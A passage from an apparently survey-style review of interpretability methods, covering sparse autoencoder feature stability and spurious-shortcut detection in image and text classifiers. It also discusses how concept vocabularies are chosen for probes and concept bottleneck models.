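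Many researchers have taken such findings as evidence against a single correct set of features, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that the findings are compatible with one. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K concept vectors from a fixed list of M "atoms", each weighted by a non-negative score, and that different sparse combinations never produce nearly the same activation.

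They then prove that the list is essentially unique if the inputs are varied enough to contain every combination of K atoms at many different strengths. No other list can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K concepts per input. A list with fewer than M concepts can describe them exactly only if some inputs need at least 2K concepts. Sparsity removes the freedom to choose R, but only if the assumptions hold. For example, the inputs would not be varied enough if stripes never appeared without grass.

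A real SAE is usually too small to contain every atom. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove a "recovery principle". An SAE with m units and the right sparsity recovers every atom that satisfies

frequency of the atom ≥ C × (total frequency of all atoms beyond the m commonest)

where C is a constant. A larger SAE should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, as they acknowledge. If the frequency of the i-th commonest atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of m, so an SAE four times as large is guaranteed only about twice as many.

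They tested three predictions with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 units on two large models that turn texts into vectors:

- Many features should persist in every larger SAE. Of the features in SAEs with 4,096 units, 72.6% for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger sizes.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched, compared with at most 15% (and typically about 1%) of PCA's directions.
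- Large SAEs should contain both general and narrow features. For first letters, places and species, average recovery was best with 65,536 or 131,072 units.

The third prediction is the most distinctive, because it implies that a general feature lost through splitting should eventually return. For words that start with "a", this happened. The table shows how often the best unit for "a" responded to words with four different beginnings:

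| Units in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The SAE with 2,048 units had separate units for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which mixed the general direction with a narrow one. But the largest SAEs could use 128 active units per text, while the small ones could use only 32. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from an overly strict limit on active units, which would make it a product of the method's settings.

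Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs have a smaller fraction of their features in common. This does not necessarily contradict the theory, because the number of common features can rise while the fraction falls. In their results, SAEs with 32,768 features had 42% in common, or about 14,000, and SAEs with 131,000 features had 30% in common, or about 39,000, although these figures come from different models. The theory would also predict that SAEs differ mainly in their rare features, which is roughly what both seed studies found.

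These results make the theory worth taking seriously, but they don't establish that atoms exist. A prediction about "many features" is easy to satisfy, and SAEs could also agree because of common patterns in the texts. Running the same comparisons on an untrained model would show how much of the agreement depends on what the model learned. A feature can also persist without the model relying on it.

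### Comparing discovered concepts with labelled ones

Another approach is to check whether a search finds concepts that people have already labelled. In the ADE20K test described earlier, even the best SAE missed over 40% of the classes. In the example pictures that Beattie and colleagues show, the k-means cluster that best matched "person" responded to roads.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, add a test in which the concept changes. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 units on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and matched the units to labels for bird features and everyday objects. A label could match a group of up to three units, since an SAE could split one concept across several units. They also subtracted the score of an SAE with random weights, because a larger SAE has more chances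 for an accidental match.

They then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one labelled property, such as a solid or a spotted breast. The score for the response is

(average change in the units for the added property) − (average change in the units for the removed property)

A group counts as 1 if any of its units is active and 0 otherwise. If the "spotted" group switches on in 60% of the pairs and the "solid" group switches off in 50%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1 out of a maximum of 2.

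This score fell to almost zero for untrained SAEs and random activations. Some existing measures failed the same check, and one gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. The test also showed that a good match can be misleading. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird pictures, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 units, while the response to edited pictures peaked early and dropped sharply. A unit matched to "sports ball" shows how this can happen, since the four pictures that activated it most were all about tennis, whether or not a ball was visible.

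Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, whereas Peng and colleagues recommend scaling up. The best size may depend on the amount of data. Peng and colleagues used 90 million texts. On the much smaller bird collection, two of the SAE types that Klotz and colleagues tested reconstructed new pictures less accurately as they grew, a sign of overfitting.

The edited pictures also affected units matched to properties that had not changed. On average, a group of units matched to such a property switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for objects. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but the rate for birds, about one in five, is not negligible when testing whether a unit is specific to its concept.

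Even a perfect score would leave part of the question open, because labels test whether a search recovers people's concepts. If the model represents an aeroplane as a shiny tube, an SAE that correctly finds the tube will match the label "aeroplane" poorly. Rocchi and colleagues therefore use known concepts only as a partial check. They take the concept vectors of a concept bottleneck model and test whether a few SAE vectors, combined with non-negative weights, can rebuild them. An SAE may pass this test and still contain many other concepts, but if it recovers none of the expected ones, there is reason to doubt the rest.

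### Artefacts or alternative descriptions?

The case for treating unstable features as artefacts is that they are rare, have little effect on average, are more common in some types of SAE than in others, and dominate when the network is random. On this view, researchers should discard them.

One could argue that activations allow several valid descriptions, since unstable features seem to share a region across runs and some of them can be described well. Paulo and Belrose lean this way when they call an SAE's features a useful decomposition rather than a list of what the model truly uses. If this view is right, we should judge each description by how well it predicts the model's behaviour, not ask which one is real. This seems reasonable, provided that we also test predictions on new and edited inputs. Otherwise "stripes on grass" would be as good as "stripes" in the example above.

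Peng and colleagues' theory suggests yet another possibility, that there is one correct description and today's SAEs recover only part of it. Three experiments could help separate these views:

- Remove the whole region spanned by one run's unstable features, then the region from another run, and compare both with random regions that contain as much of the activations. Artefacts should do no more damage than the random regions. Alternative descriptions of something the model uses should do more, and about equally in both runs.
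- Increase the SAE's size, its training data and its number of active units together. If SAEs are only incomplete, the unstable share should fall towards zero. If some concepts really occupy a plane, their features should stay unstable. Longer training alone, which left 8% unstable in GPT-2, can't distinguish the two.
- Edit inputs and see which run's features better predict the change in the output. Descriptions that predict it equally well are equally valid for that purpose.

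A mixture of these views currently fits the evidence best. Many common features recur across seeds, sizes and datasets, which is hard to explain if they are artifacts of the method. For rare features, the evidence doesn't yet show whether each is an accident of training or one of several ways to describe something real.

### Checks on a discovered concept

A researcher with a promising concept can make four fairly cheap checks before relying on it:

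1. Repeat the search with new seeds, and preferably with another size. A feature with an even chance of reappearing would turn up in all of four new runs only about 6% of the time. If a feature disappears, check whether several units in the new run can rebuild its vector together before discarding it.
2. Run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If an equally convincing version of the concept appears there, it is evidence about the inputs, not about what the model learned.
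3. Choose and describe the feature on one set of data and test it on another. With thousands of units, some will match almost any label by chance. Peng and colleagues chose each unit and its threshold on one part of the labelled data and reported its score on the rest.
4. Change the concept in the input, then remove the feature from the activations, and compare the effects on the prediction with those of unrelated edits and random removals. For an unstable feature, remove the region that it shares with the other runs as well, because another unit may encode the same information.

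## Can discovery reveal a reliance that nobody suspected?

The checks above apply to concepts that a search has already found. It is harder to tell whether a search will find a spurious feature that nobody has thought of. If a hospital suspects that its X-ray classifier relies on a tag printed on some images, it can label those images, fit a probe, and add or remove tags to see whether the predictions change. If nobody suspects the tag, the hospital won't collect the labels or run the test. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the classifier may have no shortcuts or the search may have missed them.

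### Correlated, encoded or relied on

People often confuse three claims about a spurious feature: that it correlates with the label in the data, that the model encodes it, and that the model relies on it. As earlier sections showed, a model can encode a feature without relying on it. A correlation in the data doesn't establish reliance either. One can find it without a model, for example by checking whether reviews that mention a certain director are positive more often than others.

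*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports, for example, that in MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs described earlier, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86. If a third of the pairs without "never" were contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it would be. A classifier trained on these pairs could improve its accuracy by using this shortcut, but it may have learned a better way to classify them.

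### The tag on the horse pictures

The best-known case of an unsuspected shortcut comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.) The paper compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises the local patterns in each part of a picture and then applies a linear classifier. Both were tested on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

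About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag near the bottom, and the Fisher vector classifier had learned to look for it. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied its strategies with a method called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute a heatmap for each picture with layer-wise relevance propagation. This starts with the class score and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The pixels' scores add up to the class score.
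2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group them with spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Check the eigenvalues of this network of links. A large jump from one eigenvalue to the next suggests that the groups are well separated.
5. Show the groups to a person, who looks for what the heatmaps in each one highlight.

The heatmaps for horses fell into four groups: those highlighting a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, or the tag in wide pictures.

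Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited pictures to test for reliance on the tag. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network, although both classifiers had learned from horse pictures in the same collection.

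This is convincing evidence of reliance, but people had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps before SpRAy revealed it. A better example of discovery is an artefact that SpRAy exposed in the neural network. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the gaps at the edges by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes, the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Nobody had noticed this when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes. Changing the filling method strongly affected the network's output.

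Discovery can, at least sometimes, reveal a reliance that nobody suspected. But the tag and the filling both had a fairly fixed place in the picture, which suits a method that groups small heatmaps. The tag formed two groups because its place depended on the picture's shape. A shortcut with no fixed place, such as the overall lighting, would probably be harder to find this way.

### Planting shortcuts in a classifier

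Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a more systematic test. They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In some of the training sets, they added one of three signals to a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

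To check that a classifier had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to pictures that it had assigned to other classes and computed

spurious score = share of these pictures that move to the class with the signal

A classifier counted as "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and as "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. These labels provided a known answer against which to judge the explanations.

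For heatmaps, they measured visual similarity on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag and bone age:

| Heatmap method | Match with the tag, spurious classifier | Match with the tag, normal classifier | Similarity of the two classifiers' heatmaps without the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
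| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the classifier used it, but often when it didn't, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of reliance. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a different kind of heatmap, but they were right to edit the pictures as well.

The last column gives results for a simulated user who doesn't know about the tag and has only pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this user. That seems plausible, but the numbers don't support it very clearly. On the paper's own scale, three of the four methods gave only weakly similar heatmaps for the two classifiers. The difference could come from the shortcut, or two normal classifiers could differ just as much. Either way, someone with only one classifier would have nothing to compare it with.

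Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV. When they included the spurious signal among its concepts, the scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on blur. When they used only ordinary concepts, such as clinical ones, a statistical test found no difference between the scores of the spurious and normal classifiers. This is unsurprising, because TCAV measures only the effect of the concepts it is given, and the spurious signal was not among them. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

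Finally, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was reliable enough to use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some of them were told about possible spurious signals. The table gives their median ratings, from 1 (definitely don't recommend it) to 5 (definitely recommend it):

| Explanation | Normal, not warned | Normal, warned | Spurious, not warned | Spurious, warned |
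|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious classifier. The explanations may have made people without a warning slightly more doubtful of it, but that falls well short of identifying the problem. Among people without a warning, those who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores gave the normal classifier a median rating of 4 and the spurious one a 3, while those who saw no explanations gave both a 4.

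*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, concluding that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing all kinds of explanation, unlike the separate measures for heatmaps, TCAV and influential pictures. But an explanation can contain information about a shortcut that a person looking at it would miss, so a good score would not contradict the user study.

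More seriously for our purposes, Adebayo and colleagues didn't test concept discovery. TCAV needs a list of concepts, whereas ACE, which found the basketball jerseys, and SAEs produce their own. The pictures used to simulate an unknown signal also lacked that signal. No search can find a tag in pictures that don't contain it, but the hospital's training set would contain many pictures with the tag.

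### Can a search find a concept that researchers have hidden?

Newer studies test discovery by withholding a concept or its labels from SAE training. Beattie and colleagues call their ADE20K test "controlled rediscovery", because SAE training didn't use the labels they later tried to recover. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) goes further and removes a whole class, a fish called the tench, from the SAE's training pictures. The SAE's units then detected tench less well, but still reasonably well, and their detection of chain saws hardly changed. The paper suggests that such a drop for one concept could be a sign that the concept is new.

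These results are encouraging for finding unfamiliar things in pictures. But they don't involve a classifier with a hidden shortcut, so we can't tell from them how often a search would find one.

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, come closer to that test. They use collections of pictures in which each class has its own spurious companion, such as a particular background, and check whether a method can identify it. For each candidate, they take the ten test pictures with the strongest activations and count how many contain the correct companion:

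| Collection | ConceptScope | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA (faces) | 100% | 100% |
| NICO++, three strengths of correlation | 72.9% to 74.0% | 60.0% to 66.7% |

Waterbirds and CelebA are too easy to separate the best methods. NICO++ is more informative, and ConceptScope did better on it at every correlation strength. But this test measures whether a method finds a correlation in the training data. Unlike Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, it doesn't check that a classifier has learned to use that correlation.

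### ConceptScope: unexpected patterns in pictures

ConceptScope uses an SAE trained on the activations of CLIP, which represents pictures and text in the same space. For every class, it sorts the SAE's concepts into those that help to identify the class and those that only appear alongside it:

1. Hide the part of the picture where the concept is active, and measure how well the rest matches the name of the class according to CLIP. Then do the same with only that part visible.
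2. Compute the average of two ratios, (match of the whole picture / match without the concept) and (match of the concept alone / match of the whole picture).
3. Call the concept a "target" if this average is well above the mean for the class, and "context" otherwise.
4. Call a context concept a "bias" if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean of all the context concepts.

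Suppose a picture of a sea turtle has a match of 0.30. If hiding the shell lowers this to 0.20 and the shell alone gives 0.27, the shell scores (1.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 1.2. If hiding the beach leaves the match at 0.30 and the beach alone gives 0.15, the beach scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The shell would probably count as a target and the beach as context.

In ImageNet, about 75% of the pictures labelled "leatherback sea turtle" show a beach and 15% show the turtle underwater. Choi and Lim also report less obvious patterns in photograph collections, such as necklaces on mannequins and New York City in pictures of ice rinks. The average class had 2.45 bias concepts. But the threshold for counting a concept as a bias is relative to the other concepts in the same class, so some concept will nearly always exceed it, even if the pictures are fairly balanced.

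These findings are about the data. It makes sense to start there because a shortcut may not show up in a classifier's errors. If the birds in both the training and test pictures are always over the ocean, a classifier that relies on the ocean will make no errors that reveal it. However, ConceptScope can only find what CLIP represents, as Choi and Lim acknowledge. CLIP might not clearly represent an artefact such as the repeated border pixels, and medical images may require a different model.

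They also looked at how the patterns affect 34 image classifiers. They divided the test pictures of each class by whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak, and compared the classifiers' accuracy across the groups. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong, lower when only the target was strong, lower again when only the bias was strong, and lowest when both were weak.

One would expect this if the classifiers relied on the bias concepts, but it doesn't prove that they do. In images without a beach, the turtle may also be further away or partly hidden by water. To show that a given classifier relies on the beach, one would have to put the same turtle on different backgrounds and compare the predictions.

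### HypotheSAEs: unexpected patterns in text

Movva and colleagues introduced a similar kind of search for text in 2025, called HypotheSAEs. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps:

1. Turn each text into a list of numbers with a language model, and turn that into SAE scores.
2. Use a statistical method to select the SAE units that best predict an outcome, such as the number of clicks on a headline. One option is LASSO, a regression that sets most of the weights to zero.
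3. Show a language model texts that strongly activate a selected unit and texts that don't activate it, and ask it to describe the difference.

The description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". Peng and colleagues list some of the concepts that these SAEs learned. In speeches from the US Congress, they include tax cuts for the wealthy, complaints that Congress isn't acting, and people named Katie or Kathryn, a concept few researchers would have thought to test.

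HypotheSAEs also finds properties of the data. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it isn't designed to analyse a classifier, and presents SAEfarer, a visual tool that relates SAE features to a classifier's predictions and errors.

One could adapt HypotheSAEs by using a classifier's prediction as the outcome. The simplest version would mostly find concepts that correlate with the true label, since a good classifier's predictions do too. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* could help because its version of the second step can control for other variables. Controlling for the true label would focus the search on concepts that correlate with positive predictions among reviews with the same true label. A director's name would then be more likely to stand out. This would still be only a correlation, so one would have to replace the name to test whether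 the classifier relies on it.

### From a suspicious pattern to reliance

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK includes this kind of test. Their method doesn't use activations to find candidates. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns as short programs, for example one that checks whether a sentence contains "never". The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Keep the patterns that go with a label, and check them on a separate part of the data.
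2. Find examples that have the pattern but a different label, and check whether the classifier still predicts the pattern's usual label unusually often.
3. Ask a language model to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
4. Measure how much the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the pattern's usual label.

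A program detects the word exactly, so it avoids the problem of correlated features, which *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds common even in accurate probes.

For MultiNLI, ten patterns passed the statistical checks. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, with the same result in three training runs. Neither model relied on the pattern in which the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", although its odds ratio was 10.01, much higher than that of "never". The strength of a correlation in the data is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular model relies on it.

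In film reviews, by contrast, the classifiers relied on none of the thirteen patterns that were common enough to test, although these patterns came from lists with average odds ratios of about 5. The patterns were sentiment words, and the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so they presumably replaced one such word with another or rephrased the sentence. The result suggests that the classifiers didn't depend on particular words, but they may still have relied on sentiment.

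It is less clear how well UNMASK finds shortcuts that nobody suspected. The main patterns in MultiNLI, such as negation and shared words, have been well known for years, and the training data of the language model that proposed them probably included descriptions of them. The results for online comments are better evidence of discovery in a dataset. Without access to the labels for demographic groups, UNMASK recovered six of the eight groups, missing "male" and "female". A simpler search for individual words recovered none.

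Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge two other limits. A short program can't describe a topic or a writing style, so the search can't find shortcuts based on either. And when several patterns occur in the same text, the edit removes them together, so the measured effect may be larger than the effect of any one pattern.

Even a search that uses the model's own activations can find only correlations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that data on activations and outputs generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Suppose two models each have a layer with activations (m, p), where p is 0 for every input in the data. The first model outputs m and the second outputs m + 5p. Both have the same activations and outputs on all the data, so every correlation is also the same. But adding 1 to p doesn't change the first model's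 output, while it raises the second's by 5.

If researchers have access to the model, they can use its gradients to tell these cases apart. Guo and colleagues tested this on four pairs of language models and SAEs by switching off single units. When this changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, while a linear probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe read only the last position in the text, so it predicted no change for units active only at earlier positions, which may explain part of its poor result.

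In one example, Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the unit ranked first by a correlation-based search barely changed that probability, but switching off the unit ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but the overall results agree with it.

This supports using gradients to select units when nobody knows what to look for. The estimates still depend on the inputs. If no picture contains the hospital's tag, a unit that responds only to the tag stays at zero, so switching it off changes nothing.

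## How should the list of concepts to probe be chosen?

The list of concepts to test for, called the concept vocabulary, can come from a search of the model's activations, a domain expert, an existing annotated dataset or a language model. For example, a search of the classifier's activations might turn up the hospital's tag, but a radiologist who had seen the images could also suggest it.

| Source | Cost | What it tends to miss | Whose assumptions it carries |
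|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated dataset | Very little, if the labels exist | Anything the annotators weren't asked to label | Those of the dataset's designers, who often had another task in mind |
| Domain experts | Specialists' time, then labelling | Cues from outside the subject, such as tags and eyeliner | The profession's view of what matters |
| Language model | A few queries, then labelling | Quirks of this particular dataset and model | Those in written descriptions of the classes |
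| Discovery in the model | Training and naming, then labelling | Rare concepts, and any that the search's inputs lack | Those built into the method, and those of whoever names the results |

Labelling can cost much more than writing the list. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) paid about $0.02 per concept to have GPT-4.1, an OpenAI multimodal model, name the units of an SAE, and $0.14 per concept to have it label pictures. For the 2,648 concepts they found in an ImageNet classifier, that comes to about $424 in total. They needed labels for only about 1,000 pictures per concept, because the SAE's scores showed which pictures were likely to contain it. A list written by a language model comes without such scores, and they estimate that labelling all of ImageNet for such a list with an object detector would take about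 300 days on a single graphics processor.

Some concepts on a language model's list can't be labelled. For pictures of skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch", which no picture shows, and "medical report", which was not in the data. Experts know the data better, but Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) point out in *Concepts from Representations* that experts' lists take a lot of work and may still be incomplete.

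### One classifier, two probe datasets

An annotated dataset supplies pictures as well as labels, and both affect the result. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tried three methods of explaining the same classifier with two datasets, ADE20K (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103). The classifier was a ResNet-18 that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene.

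The first method was a weighted sum of the concept labels, like the one in *ELUDE*. These concepts had the largest weights:

| Scene | With ADE20K | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Cornfield | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

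The classifier is the same in both columns, so the differences come from the datasets. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures but 0.5% of ADE20K's. Pascal's bedroom pictures also tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

The second method, network dissection, gave many of the 123 neurons very different labels on the two datasets (60 according to the paper's main text, 69 according to its appendix). One neuron was labeled "pool table" on ADE20K and "horse" on Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject the explanation that such neurons respond to both concepts, because only seven of the 69 scored highly for both labels. This argument isn't quite convincing, because the score measures overlap across a whole dataset. A neuron that responds to horses can still score poorly for "horse" if the dataset contains few horses.

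For the third method, they fitted concept vectors for 32 fairly common concepts. The probes worked well on both datasets, with an average AUC of 92.0% on ADE20K and 88.1% on Pascal, where 50% is chance. But the vectors from the two datasets for the same concept were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. The two probes may still score most pictures alike, because a probe can put almost any weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary. Testing each probe on the other dataset would show how much they disagree in practice.

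The paper recommends a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. To check the resemblance, it suggests retraining only the classifier's final layer on the probe dataset to imitate the classifier's original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal. For a bird classifier, with test pictures from the same dataset as its training pictures, it matched 89.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat these figures, like those for *ELUDE*, as upper limits for any list of concepts.

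In 2022, researchers had few labelled image collections to choose from. They can now use a multimodal model to label the classifier's own training images, as De Santis and colleagues did. This avoids much of the mismatch between the labelled images and the training data.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining the prediction "bedroom" by the presence of a bed assumes that the classifier can recognise beds. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing how well models detect concepts and classes, using average precision adjusted so that common and rare categories are comparable. The median score was 7.6% for concepts from a collection that includes ADE20K and Pascal, compared with 37.5% for the scenes. For bird attributes it was 2.3%, compared with 65.9% for the species.

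The concepts in actual explanations were not much easier to detect. For each of ten randomly chosen scenes, at least one of the five concepts that an explanation method ranked highest was harder to detect than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). For "water park" (38.3%), however, roller coasters, hot tubs and playgrounds were all easier to detect than the park.

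This comparison somewhat favours the scenes, because a whole network had learned to recognise them, while each concept had only a linear probe on a frozen network's activations. The bathroom classifier may also combine weak evidence of a bathtub with weak evidence of a shower. But a researcher can learn little about the role of screen doors in the classifier from a probe that fails to detect them. The researcher could try another layer or collect more examples, and drop the concept if neither helps.

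### How many concepts can people use?

Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran a study with 125 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each participant saw either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example pictures for each class. If the explanation used concepts, the participant marked which were present in a picture, and the interface used these answers to compute a score for each of four scenes. The true concept labels always gave the classifier's prediction the highest score, so someone who marked every concept correctly would get the right answer.

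| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts recognised, of those present | Predictions correct (guessing gives 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | Not applicable | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column shows how often the scene that scored highest based on the participant's answers matched the classifier's prediction. The concepts helped little more than the examples and took longer.

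Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how many of the classifier's predictions each explained correctly. Most preferred 8 concepts (28%), 16 (33%) or 32 (21%), and only 6% preferred 64. The paper concludes that explanations should use at most 32 concepts.

The evidence for shorter lists is stronger than the evidence for a limit of 32. No participant did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, and recognition fell more between 8 and 16 than between 16 and 32. The accuracy of the predictions hardly changed. The limit therefore rests largely on what people said they preferred, and the paper acknowledges that developers looking for a fault might accept longer explanations than the lay participants did.

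The limit probably doesn't apply to software that runs the probes. The participants had trouble recognising concepts in pictures, but software uses the probes for that and can run a thousand of them. Long lists cause other problems for software, though. If a researcher tests 1,000 irrelevant concepts at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will seem to matter by chance. A language model that reads the scores might also overlook entries in a long list, which one could test by repeating the experiment with a model in place of the participants. When a person reads the results, the limit should apply to the number of concepts in the report, not to the number tested.

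### Vocabularies in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model needs a fixed list of concepts because it computes its output from the concept scores alone. This makes it convenient for comparing lists from different sources.

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, took their list of concepts from CLIP. They trained an SAE with 8,192 units on CLIP's activations for pictures, named each unit after the closest of 20,000 common English words, and trained linear classifiers on the units' scores. The classifiers were 72.9% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 72.2% for the best of four earlier methods that used concept lists made for the task. They were also more accurate than the best earlier method on scenes (53.5% against 52.7%), but less accurate on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures (67.5% against 69.1%).

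These results are weak evidence about the quality of the vocabulary, because 8,192 scores can preserve nearly all the information in this version of CLIP's 1,024 activations whatever the units mean, as with random directions. De Santis and colleagues cite findings that a list of random words can match the accuracy of a sensible list if the random list has at least about half as many entries as the layer has activations. Researchers call this problem "leakage", because the scores carry information about the class that is unrelated to the concepts' names.

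A fairer comparison limits how many concepts a prediction can depend on. De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts it takes to account for 95% of the contributions to a class score, ignoring their signs. If four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the first two account for 90% and the first three for 96%, so the count is three. They averaged this count over pictures and classes and adjusted every model until the average was five. The table shows accuracy in percent:

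| Source of the concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, without a bottleneck | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| The classifier's own activations | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Language model, with labels from an object detector | 69.1 | 64.6 | Too expensive |
| Language model, with scores based on CLIP | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| CLIP's activations, as in *Discover-then-Name* | 48.1 | 43.9 | 60.2 |

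The classifier's own concepts did best on all three datasets, but the models differed in more than the source of the list. The last row uses CLIP in place of the original classifier, and GPT-4.1 may have labelled pictures more accurately than the object detector. The advantage shrinks when the models can use more concepts. The first three bottleneck models in the table averaged 74.2%, 72.3% and 71.1% accuracy on birds across limits of 5 to 30 concepts.

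Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, found concepts with NMF and kept only the highest scores for each picture. They counted every concept that affected the score of any class, which is stricter than counting those behind one class. On ImageNet, the results were these:

| Source of the concepts | Accuracy | Active concepts per picture |
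|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, without a bottleneck | 80.9% | Not applicable |
| NMF, highest scores only | 79.3% | 42 |
| NMF, all scores | 79.8% | 3,000 |
| Language model, with labels from an object detector | 78.8% | 3,019 |
| Language model, with scores based on CLIP | 78.1% | 4,238 |

Models using discovered concepts reached about the same accuracy with far fewer active concepts. The language model's list with detector labels was about half a point more accurate on birds and scenes, but again with many more active concepts. On birds, a bottleneck model based on people's annotations was 60.1% accurate, compared with 75.0% for the discovered concepts.

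In the cleanest comparison, Gong and colleagues changed only the source of the candidate concepts. On average over three datasets, concepts from CLIP's own activations gave better accuracy than a language model's list or common entries from WordNet, a dictionary of related words. Accuracy was already reasonable at 50 concepts and almost stopped improving at 300. It fell when the concepts came from a different image model, which suggests that a vocabulary that works well for one model may work less well for another. The benefit also depends on the subject. On pictures of skin tumours, their full method and an earlier method with a language model's list both reached 81.39% accuracy. Gong and colleagues suggest that general multimodal models can't describe tumours precisely enough.

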